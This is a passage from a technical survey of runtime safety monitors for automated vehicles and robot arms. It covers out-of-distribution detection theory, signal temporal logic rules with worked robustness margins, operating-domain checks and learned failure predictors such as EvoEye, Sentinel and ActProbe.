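Better networks might improve all of these scores, but some of the difficulty would remain. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends a conference paper from 2022, ask under what conditions any algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. For a detector h that only accepts or rejects inputs, the average error is

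R(h) = (1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h)

Here R_in is the share of familiar inputs that the detector rejects, R_out is the share of unfamiliar inputs that it accepts, and α is the share of inputs during operation that are unfamiliar. Detection is learnable if some algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best available detector as the number of training examples grows. The same algorithm must do this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration, at a rate that engineers can state in advance.

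Fang and colleagues prove that this is impossible if the combinations are unrestricted, because the familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap. Suppose a slightly misty image is equally probable under the delivery robot's training conditions and under the fog it should detect. The best detector accepts this image if one image in ten comes from fog, but rejects it if nine in ten do. The training images don't show how often fog will occur, so no algorithm can learn from them which decision is right.

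Even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, detection may not be learnable. Fang and colleagues prove this for detectors of limited complexity, which normally include neural networks. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that it holds even with no limit on the detector's complexity, and even if the number of examples required is allowed to depend on the distribution. A finite training set always has gaps, and a new input in a gap could be either unfamiliar or an ordinary image missing from the training set by chance.

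Garov and Chaudhuri also find assumptions that make detection possible. In the table, "known sample size" means engineers can calculate in advance how many examples will be enough.

| Assumption | Is detection learnable? |
|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap | Not in general |
| They never overlap, and familiar inputs fill a convex region (one without dents or holes) | Not in two or more dimensions |
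| The same, and familiar inputs have a probability density | Yes, but without a known sample size |
| A minimum distance separates them | Yes, with a known sample size if the familiar region has limited width |
| They never overlap, and the density of either kind changes smoothly | Yes, with a known sample size if the familiar region has limited width |

If every unfamiliar input is more than a distance τ from every familiar one, the detector can simply accept any input within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the training examples cover more of the region of familiar inputs.

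Filling the region can take an enormous number of examples. If the region is ten times as wide as τ, dividing it into cells of width τ gives 10 cells when images vary in one respect, 1,000 when they vary in three, and 10 billion when they vary in ten. This is one reason to measure distances between a network's features, since there are fewer features than pixels and they may separate the two kinds of input better.

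Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real data may have convenient properties that the worst cases lack, so these theorems do not show that every practical detector fails. Fang and colleagues find that detection is learnable when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style, but conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. For the delivery robot, deep snow is probably different enough from the training images to detect, while thin mist may not be. An engineer who claims that a monitor detects "anything unfamiliar" should therefore say how different an input must be from the training data for the monitor to detect it.

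### Odd combinations of ordinary objects

The lorry carrying switched-off traffic lights is difficult for all four scores because each object is familiar on its own. Hodge and colleagues argue that detection has to work at several levels, including the statistics of the data and the interactions between road users. A language model can help at this higher level because its training text contains a lot about where objects normally belong.

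Elhafsi and colleagues' monitor gives its language model a new list of the objects in view twice a second. An object detector compiles the list from a prepared vocabulary that combines objects with contexts, such as "near the road" or "on the bridge". The prompt also includes a few worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step.

The method needs neither the driving network's training data nor examples of failures. It caught most of the odd driving scenes. In the tabletop tests, it flagged 86 percent of scenes with an object that resembled the blocks or bowls, and 16 percent of scenes with an object that did not. The latter were false alarms, because an object unlike either should not confuse the robot. The simulator supplied the descriptions of the tabletop scenes directly, so errors in recognising objects did not affect the tabletop results.

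The language model's mistakes show how much its output depends on the wording of the description. When the task involved an orange bowl, the model did not flag a "light brown" hat as a problem because light brown and orange are different colours, although the two looked similar in the image. In the driving experiment, the object detector sometimes described a real stop sign as a picture on a billboard, and the language model then raised an alarm about a billboard that didn't exist. A vision-language model might avoid some of these errors because it takes the image itself as input instead of a list of objects, but it could still misread the image.

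The monitor also has no information about the abilities of the system it monitors, so it can assess whether a scene might confuse a car in general, but not whether this particular car will stop for traffic lights carried on a lorry. Elhafsi and colleagues consider fixing this a priority for further work.

Asking a large model to reason about every frame is slow, so *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) separates detection from reasoning. A fast first stage converts each observation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with stored embeddings from normal operation. If the new embedding is too far from them, the monitor flags an anomaly for a language model to reason about. This is again a distance score, but it uses features from a language model instead of the robot's own perception network.

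To set the threshold, the method scores each stored embedding against all the others. If it also compared each embedding with itself, every stored observation would match perfectly, the threshold would be far too low, and almost any new observation would trigger an alarm. The Mahalanobis detector in the driving simulator, whose false alarm rate rose from 5 to 37 percent on new drives, may have had a milder form of this problem.

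### What road-anomaly tests leave out

Public benchmarks for road anomalies, such as SegmentMeIfYouCan, mostly test whether a detector can find objects of unknown kinds. In photographs of streets, annotators have outlined objects outside the usual driving categories, such as animals on the road, and the detector has to mark the same pixels. The lorry carrying traffic lights would not count as an anomaly on such a benchmark, because lorries and traffic lights are both ordinary categories, so a detector could get a perfect score and still miss it.

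Koutsoukos used a similar design with photographs from an airport. He trained a detector on 23,403 images of aircraft and ground vehicles, then tested it on 3,249 further images of the same classes and 1,135 images of people, which served as the unknown class. The area under the ROC curve was about 0.85, meaning a random image of a person scored higher than a random image of a familiar class about 85 percent of the time. This is not very high for a monitor meant to notice people on a runway.

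Elhafsi and colleagues included odd combinations in their simulated scenes, but only 50 anomalies of three kinds, all of which they had thought of in advance. Each anomaly was also an object that someone could add to the scene. A missing manhole cover would not appear in a list of visible objects, and a cyclist riding the wrong way looks normal in a single image. To detect the cyclist's error, a monitor would need to compare several frames and have data on the correct direction of traffic.

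## Checking stated rules and the limits of the operating domain

A high novelty score means that an image is unusual, but it doesn't give the reason. Engineers can instead write a rule, such as a speed limit for fog, and build a monitor that checks it while the vehicle drives. An alarm then identifies which rule the vehicle broke. Each rule must be precise enough for a computer to evaluate, and the vehicle must be able to measure every quantity in it.

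### A speed limit for fog

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. A rule in STL combines comparisons using "and", "or" and "not", along with words for time such as "always" and "eventually". For an automated shuttle bus, engineers might require that visibility is always at least 60 metres or speed is at most 10 metres per second:

□ (visibility ≥ 60 ∨ speed ≤ 10)

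The square means "always" and ∨ means "or". The bus may drive fast in clear air but must drive slowly in fog.

STL also defines a margin for each rule, called the robustness value, which is positive when the rule holds and negative when the vehicle breaks it. The table follows the standard definition, which Zhang, An and colleagues (2023) review in *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*.

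| Part of a rule | Its margin |
|---|---|
| a ≥ c | a − c |
| a ≤ c | c − a |
| not A | the margin of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | the smaller of the two margins |
| A or B | the larger of the two margins |
| always A | the smallest margin of A over the period |
| eventually A | the largest margin of A over the period |

At a visibility of 45 metres and a speed of 8 metres per second, the visibility margin is 45 − 60 = −15 and the speed margin is 10 − 8 = 2. The larger margin counts, so the bus satisfies the rule by 2. If the bus speeds up to 12 metres per second, the margins become −15 and −2, and it breaks the rule by 2. A drive that includes both moments has a robustness value of −2.

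### Margins in different units

The "or" in this rule compares metres with metres per second. In *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic*, Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) point out that the resulting margin has no direct physical meaning. If engineers switch to kilometres per hour, the margin at the lower speed rises from 2 to 7.2. The sign stays the same, so an alarm at zero is unaffected, but the units matter if engineers want a warning before the margin reaches zero or a comparison between rules.

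The usual remedy is to divide each margin by a known range or limit. Dividing by the limits turns the two margins at 8 metres per second into −15/60 = −0.25 and 2/10 = 0.2. *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) gives an example that joins two conditions with "and", in which a robot's position must exceed 5 on a scale of 0 to 10 and its battery must be above 30 percent. At position 6, the unscaled margin is 1 whether the battery is at 31 percent or full. Dividing by the ranges lowers the margin at 31 percent to 0.01, which shows that the battery is close to its limit.

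Scaling all margins by one common range can also mislead. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) gives the example of a rule that requires a car's speed to stay below 50 or its engine to exceed 2,700 revolutions per minute, each within a set time. The car never goes faster than 5, so the speed margin is 45. Dividing that by 2,100, the largest possible engine margin, gives 0.02, which makes the car seem close to breaking the rule, whereas dividing by 50, the largest possible speed margin, gives 0.9.

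### Verdicts on an unfinished drive

An "always" rule covers the whole drive, but the monitor has data only on the part driven so far. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) therefore computes the lowest and highest robustness values the drive could still reach.

Suppose the bus can travel at up to 20 metres per second and its visibility sensor reads from 0 to 200 metres. The lowest possible margin is −10, which occurs at full speed in zero visibility. If the smallest margin so far is 2, the final value will lie between −10 and 2, so the verdict is "unknown". Once the margin has dropped to −2, the final value must lie between −10 and −2, so the verdict is "violated". The monitor can't return "satisfied" until the drive is over.

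A final verdict of "violated" is not very useful for a vehicle that keeps driving. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a car must stay below a speed of 10 for 100 time units, but it exceeds the limit from time 20 to 35 and from 40 to 45. The standard monitor reaches its worst value, −5, at time 30 and stays there, so it doesn't show when the first violation ends or the second begins. Zhang and colleagues' monitor checks whether each new moment contributes to a violation, so it separates the two violations.

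A simpler solution for the fog rule is to have the monitor report only the current margin. Rules with deadlines are harder. If the bus must slow to 10 metres per second within 3 seconds of entering fog, nobody can tell on entry whether it will comply. Chalupa and colleagues rewrite such rules so that they refer only to the past. The monitor would raise an alarm if visibility was below 60 metres 3 seconds ago and the speed has been above 10 metres per second ever since. This delays detection by at least 3 seconds.

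Their language can also express some requirements that STL cannot. For example, a rule can require a signal to settle to within 0.5 of some steady value in at most 10 time units after a disturbance, and stay there for 8. The rule doesn't fix the steady value in advance, so the monitor searches for the best one. In one of their examples, the signal still varies by 1.25 during its calmest stretch. The best steady value is therefore 0.625 from the signal's highest and lowest points in that stretch, which gives a margin of 0.5 − 0.625 = −0.125.

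### Checking the plan against traffic law

A monitor can check a vehicle's planned movements instead of waiting for it to break a rule. *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) applies rules from Chinese traffic law to the planned trajectories of Apollo, the driving software from the diagnostic-graph experiments. One rule requires fog lights and hazard lights on a foggy day. The law doesn't define "foggy", so the formal version of the rule defines it as a fog level of at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

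Another rule requires a vehicle that isn't turning right to slow almost to a standstill within 3 seconds if the light is red and the stop line is less than 2 metres ahead. In a worked example, Apollo plans the next 8 seconds of driving and predicts that the light will turn red at the end. The car would be 44 metres from the stop line at the start, 8.15 metres away after 6 seconds, and past the line after 8. The margin is the distance to the line minus 2, so it falls from 42 to 6.15 in the first 6 seconds. That is below the warning threshold of 10, so the monitor flags the 6-second point before the car has moved. *REDriver* then shifts the planned position at that point back by 7.7 metres.

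Sun and colleagues report that this significantly reduced violations in scenarios designed to cause them. But they assume that the sensor data are accurate, and the check depends on Apollo's predictions of the light and other road users.

### Turning the operating domain into conditions

An operating domain is also a set of rules. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) defines monitoring the domain as checking whether the conditions the sensors currently measure satisfy the specification. Engineers therefore have to translate the written domain into measurable quantities with limits. The OpenODD standard helps with the first step of this translation. According to *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), it sorts conditions into scenery, environment and dynamic objects, in a form that both people and computers can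 read. *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (2021) also includes the vehicle's own state in the domain, such as a minimum tyre pressure.

For the shuttle bus, part of an invented translation might look like this.

| Written domain | Measurable condition | Source of the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Roads in one district | Position inside a boundary | GPS and a map |
| Sound tyres | Pressure above a minimum | Pressure sensors |
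| No dense fog | Visibility of at least 60 metres | An estimate from camera or lidar |
| No ice | Friction coefficient of at least 0.3 | No direct sensor |

The approach cone that Dario and colleagues use for landing aircraft fits this form well, with six ranges joined by "and", including a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a roll of at most 10 degrees either way. They note that engineers can verify and certify monitors built from such rules.

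Weather limits are harder to define precisely. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* uses the example of an automated truck that may drive on motorways and slip roads but not in heavy snowfall. A map can show whether the truck is on a motorway, but someone has to decide how much snow counts as heavy. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020) argues that some uncertainty about the boundary is unavoidable, because driving in public traffic always carries risk. A vehicle designed cautiously enough to avoid this uncertainty would barely be able to drive.

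A monitor can also predict whether the vehicle will leave its operating domain. *Managing driving modes* proposes predicting conditions over the next few time steps and calculating the probability that they will exceed the domain's limits. A moderate probability triggers a standard warning to the driver, and a higher one triggers a critical warning.

### Conditions that no sensor measures

Road friction shows why a missing measurement matters. *ODD-Centric Contextual Sensitivity Analysis Applied To A Non-Linear Vehicle Dynamics Model* (2023) treats the friction coefficient μ as both a property of the operating domain and a quantity that determines how the vehicle moves. At speed v, a vehicle's braking distance is about v² / (2μg), where g is 9.81 m/s². At 10 m/s, that is 7 metres on a dry road with μ = 0.7, but 51 metres on ice with μ = 0.1. On that ice, in fog with 45 metres of visibility,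 the bus could obey the speed limit for fog and still be unable to stop for an obstacle when it comes into view.

When a vehicle cannot measure road grip directly, engineers can substitute a related quantity that it does measure, such as air temperature combined with a rain sensor reading. This can cause a false alarm on a cold road that grips well because it has been salted, and can miss ice on a bridge when the air is above freezing. Wheel slip is more direct evidence, but it appears only once the tyres are losing grip.

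If no proxy is good enough, the monitor can treat the condition as unknown. The interval method of Deshmukh and colleagues treats future values this way, and the same arithmetic works for a missing sensor. Suppose the bus's visibility sensor fails, and visibility could be anywhere from 0 to 200 metres. At 8 metres per second, the fog rule still holds with a margin of at least 2, whatever the visibility. At 12 metres per second, the margin could be anywhere from −2 to 140, so the cautious response is to slow down.

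A learned component can also estimate the missing quantity from camera images. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) does this for STL rules about the past and uses conformal calibration to bound the error. One version estimates the current quantities and reconstructs their history, while the other directly estimates the margins of the rule's time-dependent parts. In a test with pedestrians at a crossroads, the first version gave tighter bounds for rules covering a short time, and the second gave bounds up to four times tighter for rules covering a long time. Both met their guarantee on recorded Waymo drives, but such guarantees hold only if new drives resemble the calibration data.

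*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) excludes neural detectors from its method because they would need their own training, safety evidence and operating domain. If fog degrades the network that estimates visibility, the bus's fog rule may fail in the conditions it is meant to cover.

Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, argue that the extra networks needed for this translation are often resource-intensive and brittle, and that their outputs may not match the intended meaning. Their rules instead compare the embedding of the current observation with embeddings of reference observations. A rule might say that the current view must never be too similar to a set of pictures of dense fog. This avoids estimating a distance in metres, but the alarm is then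 based on how similar the pictures are, which is harder to interpret than a visibility of 45 metres.

### The Connected Dependability Cage

Rules cover only what engineers have written down, so some designs pair them with a detector of unfamiliar scenes. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) presents such a design for a car's perception system.

The first part, the Function Monitor, checks for correct behaviour. It calculates a safe zone around the car from its speed, steering angle, braking distance and size. Its rule is that a majority of independent perception networks must confirm every object in this zone. The monitor compares each object's class, distance and dimensions across the networks, using tolerances from a hazard analysis. It ignores objects outside the zone, which avoids alarms about disagreements that don't affect safety.

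The second part, the Anomaly Monitor, uses autoencoders and related networks to look for scenes unlike the training data. When it raises an alarm, the car should switch to a simpler perception method that finds objects by their shape in lidar data. Both monitors also save the sensor data so that engineers can retrain the networks. A remote operator can take over if the car can't resolve the problem.

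Aslam and colleagues tested the monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park in Clausthal-Zellerfeld, Germany. To test the Function Monitor, they put a box with a poster of a car on the road. The camera network classified it as a truck, while the lidar network assigned it no vehicle class. When the box entered the safe zone, the monitor detected the disagreement and the car made an emergency stop. With only two networks, the monitor could not use a majority vote to identify which was wrong, but stopping was still reasonable because the box was in the way.

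In a test of the Anomaly Monitor, a person lay down in the car's path. The training data contained pedestrians, but none in this position. The monitor raised an alarm and the car stopped. The researchers then retrained the perception network with the recording and repeated the test. The network recognised a pedestrian, and there was no alarm or emergency stop. A detector of unfamiliar scenes is meant to work this way, but the person was still in the road, so safety now depended on perception and planning. Success after retraining on one recording also doesn't show that the network will recognise other people lying in other streets.

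The trial shows that each monitor can work in a real car, but Aslam and colleagues describe it as qualitative. It produced no rates of misses or false alarms. They tested the two monitors separately and did not validate the switch to the simpler perception method.

### From a safety case to a monitor

To decide which rules to write, engineers can start from the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough under stated assumptions. If a claim in that argument depends on a condition that can change during operation, a monitor should check that condition. Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, describe a process for deriving such checks. They used it while developing four prototype vehicles in a German research project.

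Their example is a pedestrian on a crossing.

1. Safety engineers identify the hazard, which is a collision after the car fails to detect the pedestrian.
2. They name a performance indicator, meaning a measurable quantity that shows how well the system is working. Here it is the probability of a missed detection.
3. The car can't measure this probability, so the experts on the perception software propose proxies, such as disagreement within an ensemble, the time of day, the weather and the car's speed.
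4. The same experts also work upwards from known faults. Dirt on the lens, glare and overheating suggest further indicators, such as the temperature of the hardware.
5. A coordinator merges the proposals into one list, with a description, unit, possible range and uncertainty for each indicator.
6. The system's architects define how each signal will reach the monitor, if the hardware and software allow it.

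The sixth step can undo the earlier ones. If the architects can't provide the signal an indicator needs, the car can't observe that indicator, and the others have to look for a replacement.

Most of the obstacles that Schubert and colleagues report were organisational. The project involved about 40 institutions, and before the process was introduced it was often unclear who had to specify which signals. Software experts often saw supplying the information as an extra burden. The vehicles came from an earlier project, so new members first had to learn an existing architecture. The documentation tool was easy to use but had no formal links between requirements and signals, and the team did not achieve fully traceable records. An engineer who later changes a signal may therefore not know which safety claim depends on it.

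The process also doesn't cover how to set thresholds, and Schubert and colleagues found no simple way to derive the vehicle's responses, though a working monitor needs both. They consider the process helpful, but they base this on their own experience and didn't compare it with a project that worked differently.

### Rules for what nobody foresaw

When a rule-based monitor raises an alarm, engineers know which condition failed and by how much. An operator can act on a report such as "visibility 45 metres, speed 12 metres per second", and an investigator can check it.

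People can't write rules for situations they haven't foreseen. For example, nobody would have put a lorry carrying switched-off traffic lights on a list of forbidden scenes before somebody met one. A monitor also checks only whether a rule is followed, not whether the rule is sensible. The fog rule permits 10 metres per second even when visibility is 5 metres, so the monitor would raise no alarm at that speed.

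A good rule can describe a danger without specifying its cause. A limit on visibility applies to fog, smoke from a burning car or dust from a building site. The factory robot's rule about braking distance works for a sofa or an elephant as well as for a pedestrian. A rule against stopping in the middle of a junction partly covers even the lorry. But that alarm would come late, when the car is already stopping, and it would be false if the car were stopping for a pedestrian.

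This seems a good reply as long as the unforeseen cause changes a quantity that the vehicle measures correctly. The cone monitor of Dario and colleagues could not detect the added fog, or the blur, noise and other defects in their 33,180 altered images. An unforeseen object can also make the measurement wrong. When the simulated car's camera and lidar both missed the deer, the measured distance to the nearest obstacle would have satisfied any rule about braking.

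## Predicting that a driving or robot policy is about to fail

A rule about braking distance gives no warning if the car measures the distance wrongly. Engineers can instead build a monitor that predicts failures directly, such as a collision or a dropped object. It watches the policy, the function that turns observations into driving or robot actions, for behaviour that tends to come before a failure.

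Some of these monitors learn only from normal or successful runs, while others also learn from runs that ended in failure. Failed runs give a monitor more to learn from, but it may still not recognise a new kind of failure.

### Reconstruction error as a warning

SelfOracle, a monitor from 2020, tries to predict bad driving from camera images. It was tested in the Udacity driving simulator, which Stocco and Tonella describe and use again in *Towards Anomaly Detectors that Learn Continuously* (2020). An autoencoder learned to reconstruct images from sunny drives, and a large reconstruction error warned that the car might soon misbehave. To set the threshold, the researchers fitted a probability distribution to the errors on normal images and chose an acceptable false alarm rate. The test drives added rain, fog, snow or a change from day to night. The best version used a variational autoencoder,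 but its false alarm rate in normal conditions was not negligible.

Stocco and Tonella trace both false alarms and missed dangers to a mismatch between the autoencoder and the driving network, which may learn from the same images but cope differently with new ones. The monitor raises a false alarm when the autoencoder rebuilds a scene badly but the driving network can handle it. It misses a danger when the autoencoder rebuilds a scene well but the driving network can't handle it.

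Stocco and Tonella's remedy is to keep training the autoencoder on its likely false alarms, which are images that have a high reconstruction error even though the car is still driving well. The car can count as driving well if it is less than 1.5 metres off its line, or if the driving network gives nearly the same answer when it processes the image several times with random parts of the network switched off (Monte Carlo dropout). Nobody has to label the images, because an autoencoder trains without labels. In a preliminary evaluation, they report far fewer false alarms and no loss in anomaly detection.

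However, this method can make a correct early alarm look like a false one, because a car that is about to leave the road may still be near the middle of its lane a second earlier. Retraining on that image would train the monitor not to raise an alarm when it should.

### Comparing answers on altered images

SelfOracle gives an image the same score whichever network is driving, so it can't detect a badly trained network. *MARMOT* (Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues, 2023) proposes a monitor that tests the driving network directly. The monitor makes an altered copy of each camera image, runs the network on both, and checks whether the two outputs are related as they should be.

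One alteration is to mirror the image. If the network steers by s on the original, it should steer by −s on the mirrored copy, where its actual answer is s′. The score is the size of the discrepancy:

u = | −s − s′ |

Suppose the network steers 0.30 to the left on the original. It should steer 0.30 to the right on the copy. If it steers only 0.10 to the right, the score is 0.20. The other four alterations darken the image, raise its contrast, add noise or blur it slightly, and the steering should hardly change. The monitor combines the scores of recent frames so that one odd frame doesn't trigger an alarm. Its threshold is proportional to the highest score on the training data.

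Ayerdi and colleagues tested the monitor on a small physical vehicle and in a simulator. They distinguish external anomalies, such as fog, from internal ones, such as a network that learned from wrongly labelled images. The monitor detected up to 65 percent of external anomalies and 100 percent of internal ones in the physical vehicle, compared with 54 and 88 percent in the simulator. They report that it matched or beat an ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout and SelfOracle, and that it detected internal anomalies earlier.

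The two answers can agree and both be wrong, since a network that fails to detect a kerb will probably miss it in a slightly darker picture too. They can also disagree when the network is wrong only about the copy. Ayerdi and colleagues argue that this still indicates uncertainty, provided the copy is an image the network ought to handle. That condition limits the method, because mirroring works for keeping a small car on a track but would put oncoming traffic on the wrong side of a busy street.

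### Learning from simulated collisions

Interactions among modules can cause a collision even if the camera image is ordinary and each module's output looks normal. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) therefore trains a monitor on messages from across the driving software. It uses Apollo, the software from the diagnostic-graph experiments, in the CARLA driving simulator.

1. Twenty times a second, the monitor reads the detected obstacles, their predicted paths, the car's planned path and its control commands.
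2. A small neural network merges these messages into one list of numbers and combines the lists from the latest five frames.
3. It outputs a score between 0 and 1 for the risk of a collision within the next 3 seconds.

The simulator records every collision, so the researchers can label each frame automatically. They used two situations. On a highway, six other vehicles overtook, cut in or braked suddenly. At a junction without protected turns, five vehicles crossed the car's path or merged with it.

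For comparison, they tested two rule-based monitors and an autoencoder inspired by SelfOracle. One rule-based monitor computes the time to collision, and the other, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, checks formulas for safe behaviour such as keeping enough distance. The autoencoder received the same messages as EvoEye, not camera images. The table gives the share of dangerous frames that each monitor caught, with thresholds chosen to target false alarms on 5 percent of safe frames.

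| Monitor | Highway | Junction |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0% | 35.0% |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | 0% | 2.0% |
| Autoencoder | 11.1% | 23.4% |
| EvoEye, first version | 48.9% | 64.8% |
| EvoEye, after further training | 56.4% | 75.0% |

The first version raised an alarm before all 25 highway collisions and 98 of the 99 junction collisions, with a median lead time of 4.2 seconds on the highway and 2.8 seconds at the junction. At the junction, the time-to-collision rule warned of every collision, but only 1.1 seconds ahead, while the autoencoder gave 3.7 seconds' warning but missed 17 collisions.

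The false alarms make these results less impressive. Judging from the published precision, EvoEye also raised an alarm in 42 of the 50 highway runs without a collision, and in 26 of the 33 at the junction. A stricter threshold cut the junction's false alarms to 4 runs, but the monitor then caught only 64 of the 99 crashes. The long highway lead time is also doubtful. The monitor's task was to predict collisions within 3 seconds, so a median of 4.2 seconds means that at least half of the first alarms came on frames labelled safe, and some of those alarms may have been luck. However, the researchers chose these situations because they are dangerous, and ordinary driving would probably trigger fewer alarms.

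### Searching for the monitor's mistakes

EvoEye uses the monitor's errors to choose new simulations for further training. For each past run, the system averages the difference between the predicted risk and the correct label over all frames. It picks a past run at random. If runs with similar settings had large or widely varying errors, the next simulation will probably use settings close to theirs. Otherwise, the system draws new settings from the whole range. After every 20 simulations, it retrains the monitor and recalculates the errors.

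Cheng and colleagues ran this search for six hours and compared it with six hours of random new runs. After the search, the monitor caught 31.2 percent of the dangerous frames that its first version had missed on the highway, and 47.9 percent of those at the junction. After the random runs, it caught 13.5 and 38.8 percent. A third method, which searched for collisions instead of the monitor's errors, did slightly worse than random runs.

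More data doesn't help every monitor. When Cheng and colleagues applied the same search to the autoencoder, its results barely changed, perhaps because an autoencoder learns only from safe frames, so it can't use the new collisions.

### Why varied actions are a poor warning sign

Robot arms add a further difficulty because many of their policies are generative, meaning they draw each action at random from a learned distribution. Examples are π0, OpenVLA and GR00T, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Sampling several actions and raising an alarm if they differ widely can cause false alarms, because the samples may differ when the policy has several good ways to do the task, not only when it is uncertain.

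The standard deviation of a policy's sampled paths can be a poor predictor of failure. Suppose a mug stands between a robot arm and a bowl. In the training demonstrations, half the people moved the arm around the left of the mug and half around the right, so the policy's sampled paths pass 10 centimetres to the left or right. Their standard deviation is 10 centimetres, although every path is safe. If the policy instead mistakes a spoon for the bowl and every sample heads straight for it, the standard deviation is close to zero, although the robot is about to fail. An ensemble has the same problem if some of its networks produce paths to the left and others to the right.

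A better sign is whether the policy keeps to its choice. Many generative policies output an action chunk, a short plan for the next several steps. The robot carries out the first part and then plans again, so successive chunks overlap in time. Once the arm has started to move left, the new plan should also go left. If the plan keeps switching sides, the arm may waver in front of the mug and eventually hit it or run out of time.

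### Sentinel

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) presents Sentinel, which combines this idea with a check on the task itself. Its first detector, STAC, samples several plans at each decision and measures the statistical distance between successive sets over the time steps they share. Comparing whole sets allows for the two routes around the mug, because while the arm could still take either one, both sets contain left and right paths in similar proportions and the distance is small.

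STAC is meant to catch erratic behaviour, so it would probably miss the arm that heads steadily for the spoon. Sentinel's second detector therefore uses a vision-language model to judge whether the task is progressing. Neither detector needs examples of failure. Agia tested Sentinel on simulated tasks that included closing a box and covering an object, and on a real robot that had to tuck in a chair.

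### Learning from successes and failures

FAIL-Detect (2025) also learns without examples of failure. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes FAIL-Detect's score, LogpZO, as coming from a model of how probable the robot's behaviour is. Like a novelty score for images, LogpZO can miss a failure that looks ordinary and raise a false alarm when the robot succeeds in an unusual way.

SAFE (2025) trains a small second network, called a probe, to convert the policy's internal features just before the final layer into a risk score. The probe learns from runs labelled as successes or failures to predict the outcome from every moment of a run. SAFE uses successful calibration runs to set an alarm threshold that changes over the course of a run.

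ActProbe reads none of the policy's internal features. Huang and colleagues calculate two numbers from the action chunks that the policy produces anyway. The first, temporal consistency error, is the average squared difference between the overlapping parts of two successive chunks. If each chunk covers H steps, the robot carries out s of them before planning again, and each action has D components, then

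TCE = (1 / ((H − s) D)) Σ ‖a_old − a_new‖²

where the sum runs over the H − s shared steps. Suppose four steps overlap and the action is a single sideways movement. If the old plan moved 2 centimetres left at every step and the new one moves 2 centimetres right, each difference is 4 and the TCE is 16. If the new plan differs by 1 centimetre in only one of the four steps, it is 0.25.

The second number, action chunk magnitude, measures how large the planned movements are:

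ACM = √(Σ ‖a‖²)

The sum runs over all H steps. Successful handling usually involves small, smooth movements, and Huang and colleagues observe that oversized corrections often come before a failure.

A small network receives both numbers and the fraction of the time limit that has elapsed. It keeps a memory of earlier steps, so it can react to a slow drift as well as a sudden jump. A written description of the task sets the starting state of that memory, which lets the network apply different standards to different tasks, such as opening a drawer and pouring coffee.

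ActProbe uses one plan at a time, whereas STAC compares sets of plans. In the mug example, the single plan could switch from the left route to the right while both are still open, causing a false alarm. But when Huang and colleagues compared the two approaches with the π0.5 policy, overlapping single plans predicted failure better than resampled ones. Perhaps most of these tasks had few equally good routes, or resampling added noise.

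### What each monitor needs

SAFECAST, the last row of the table, is an extension of SAFE.

| Monitor | Access to internals | Examples of failure | Extra computing in operation | Knowledge of the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | No | No | An autoencoder | Images of normal driving |
| MARMOT | No | No | One more run of the driving network per altered image | How each alteration should affect the steering |
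| EvoEye | Messages between modules | Simulated collisions | About 2.5 milliseconds per check | Simulations of the traffic situations |
| Sentinel | No | No | Repeated sampling and a vision-language model | The goal, to judge progress |
| FAIL-Detect | No | No | A probability model | Successful runs |
| SAFE | Yes | Yes | A small probe | Labelled runs |
| ActProbe | No | Yes | About 3 milliseconds per plan | A written description and a time limit |
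| SAFECAST | Yes | Yes, some under altered conditions | Same as SAFE | Labelled runs and likely changes in conditions |

A company that buys a closed policy can't use SAFE, because it can't read the policy's internal features. ActProbe doesn't need those features, but it still has to be trained on enough examples of the robot failing. Collecting them is easy in simulation, but with a real robot it can mean paying for broken dishes.

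### New tasks in simulation

Huang and colleagues trained several detectors on the same simulated runs, 50 per task, then tested them on new runs of the same tasks and on held-out tasks. The tasks came from LIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks, and RoboCasa, a set of household tasks. The score is the area under the ROC curve for telling failed runs from successful ones, and random guessing gives 50 percent. To test early detection, they used only the first quarter of each run. The table averages their results over four combinations of policy and simulator.

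| Detector | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ActProbe | 76.0% | 73.8% |
| SAFE, simpler version | 76.5% | 64.8% |
| FAIL-Detect's score | 67.5% | 60.9% |
| Consistency of single plans, three combinations only | 67.1% | 68.3% |

The last row is a reduced form of STAC, without repeated sampling or the vision-language model, so it doesn't measure Sentinel as a whole.

SAFE and ActProbe are about equally good on familiar tasks, but SAFE loses almost 12 points on new ones. According to Huang and colleagues, internal features mix the look of the scene with the behaviour of the policy, so a small probe learns what failure looks like in particular scenes. FAIL-Detect's score also drops, although it never used examples of failure. The consistency measure doesn't drop. Performance on new tasks seems to depend on whether the signal itself changes from task to task, and not only on whether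 the training data included failures.

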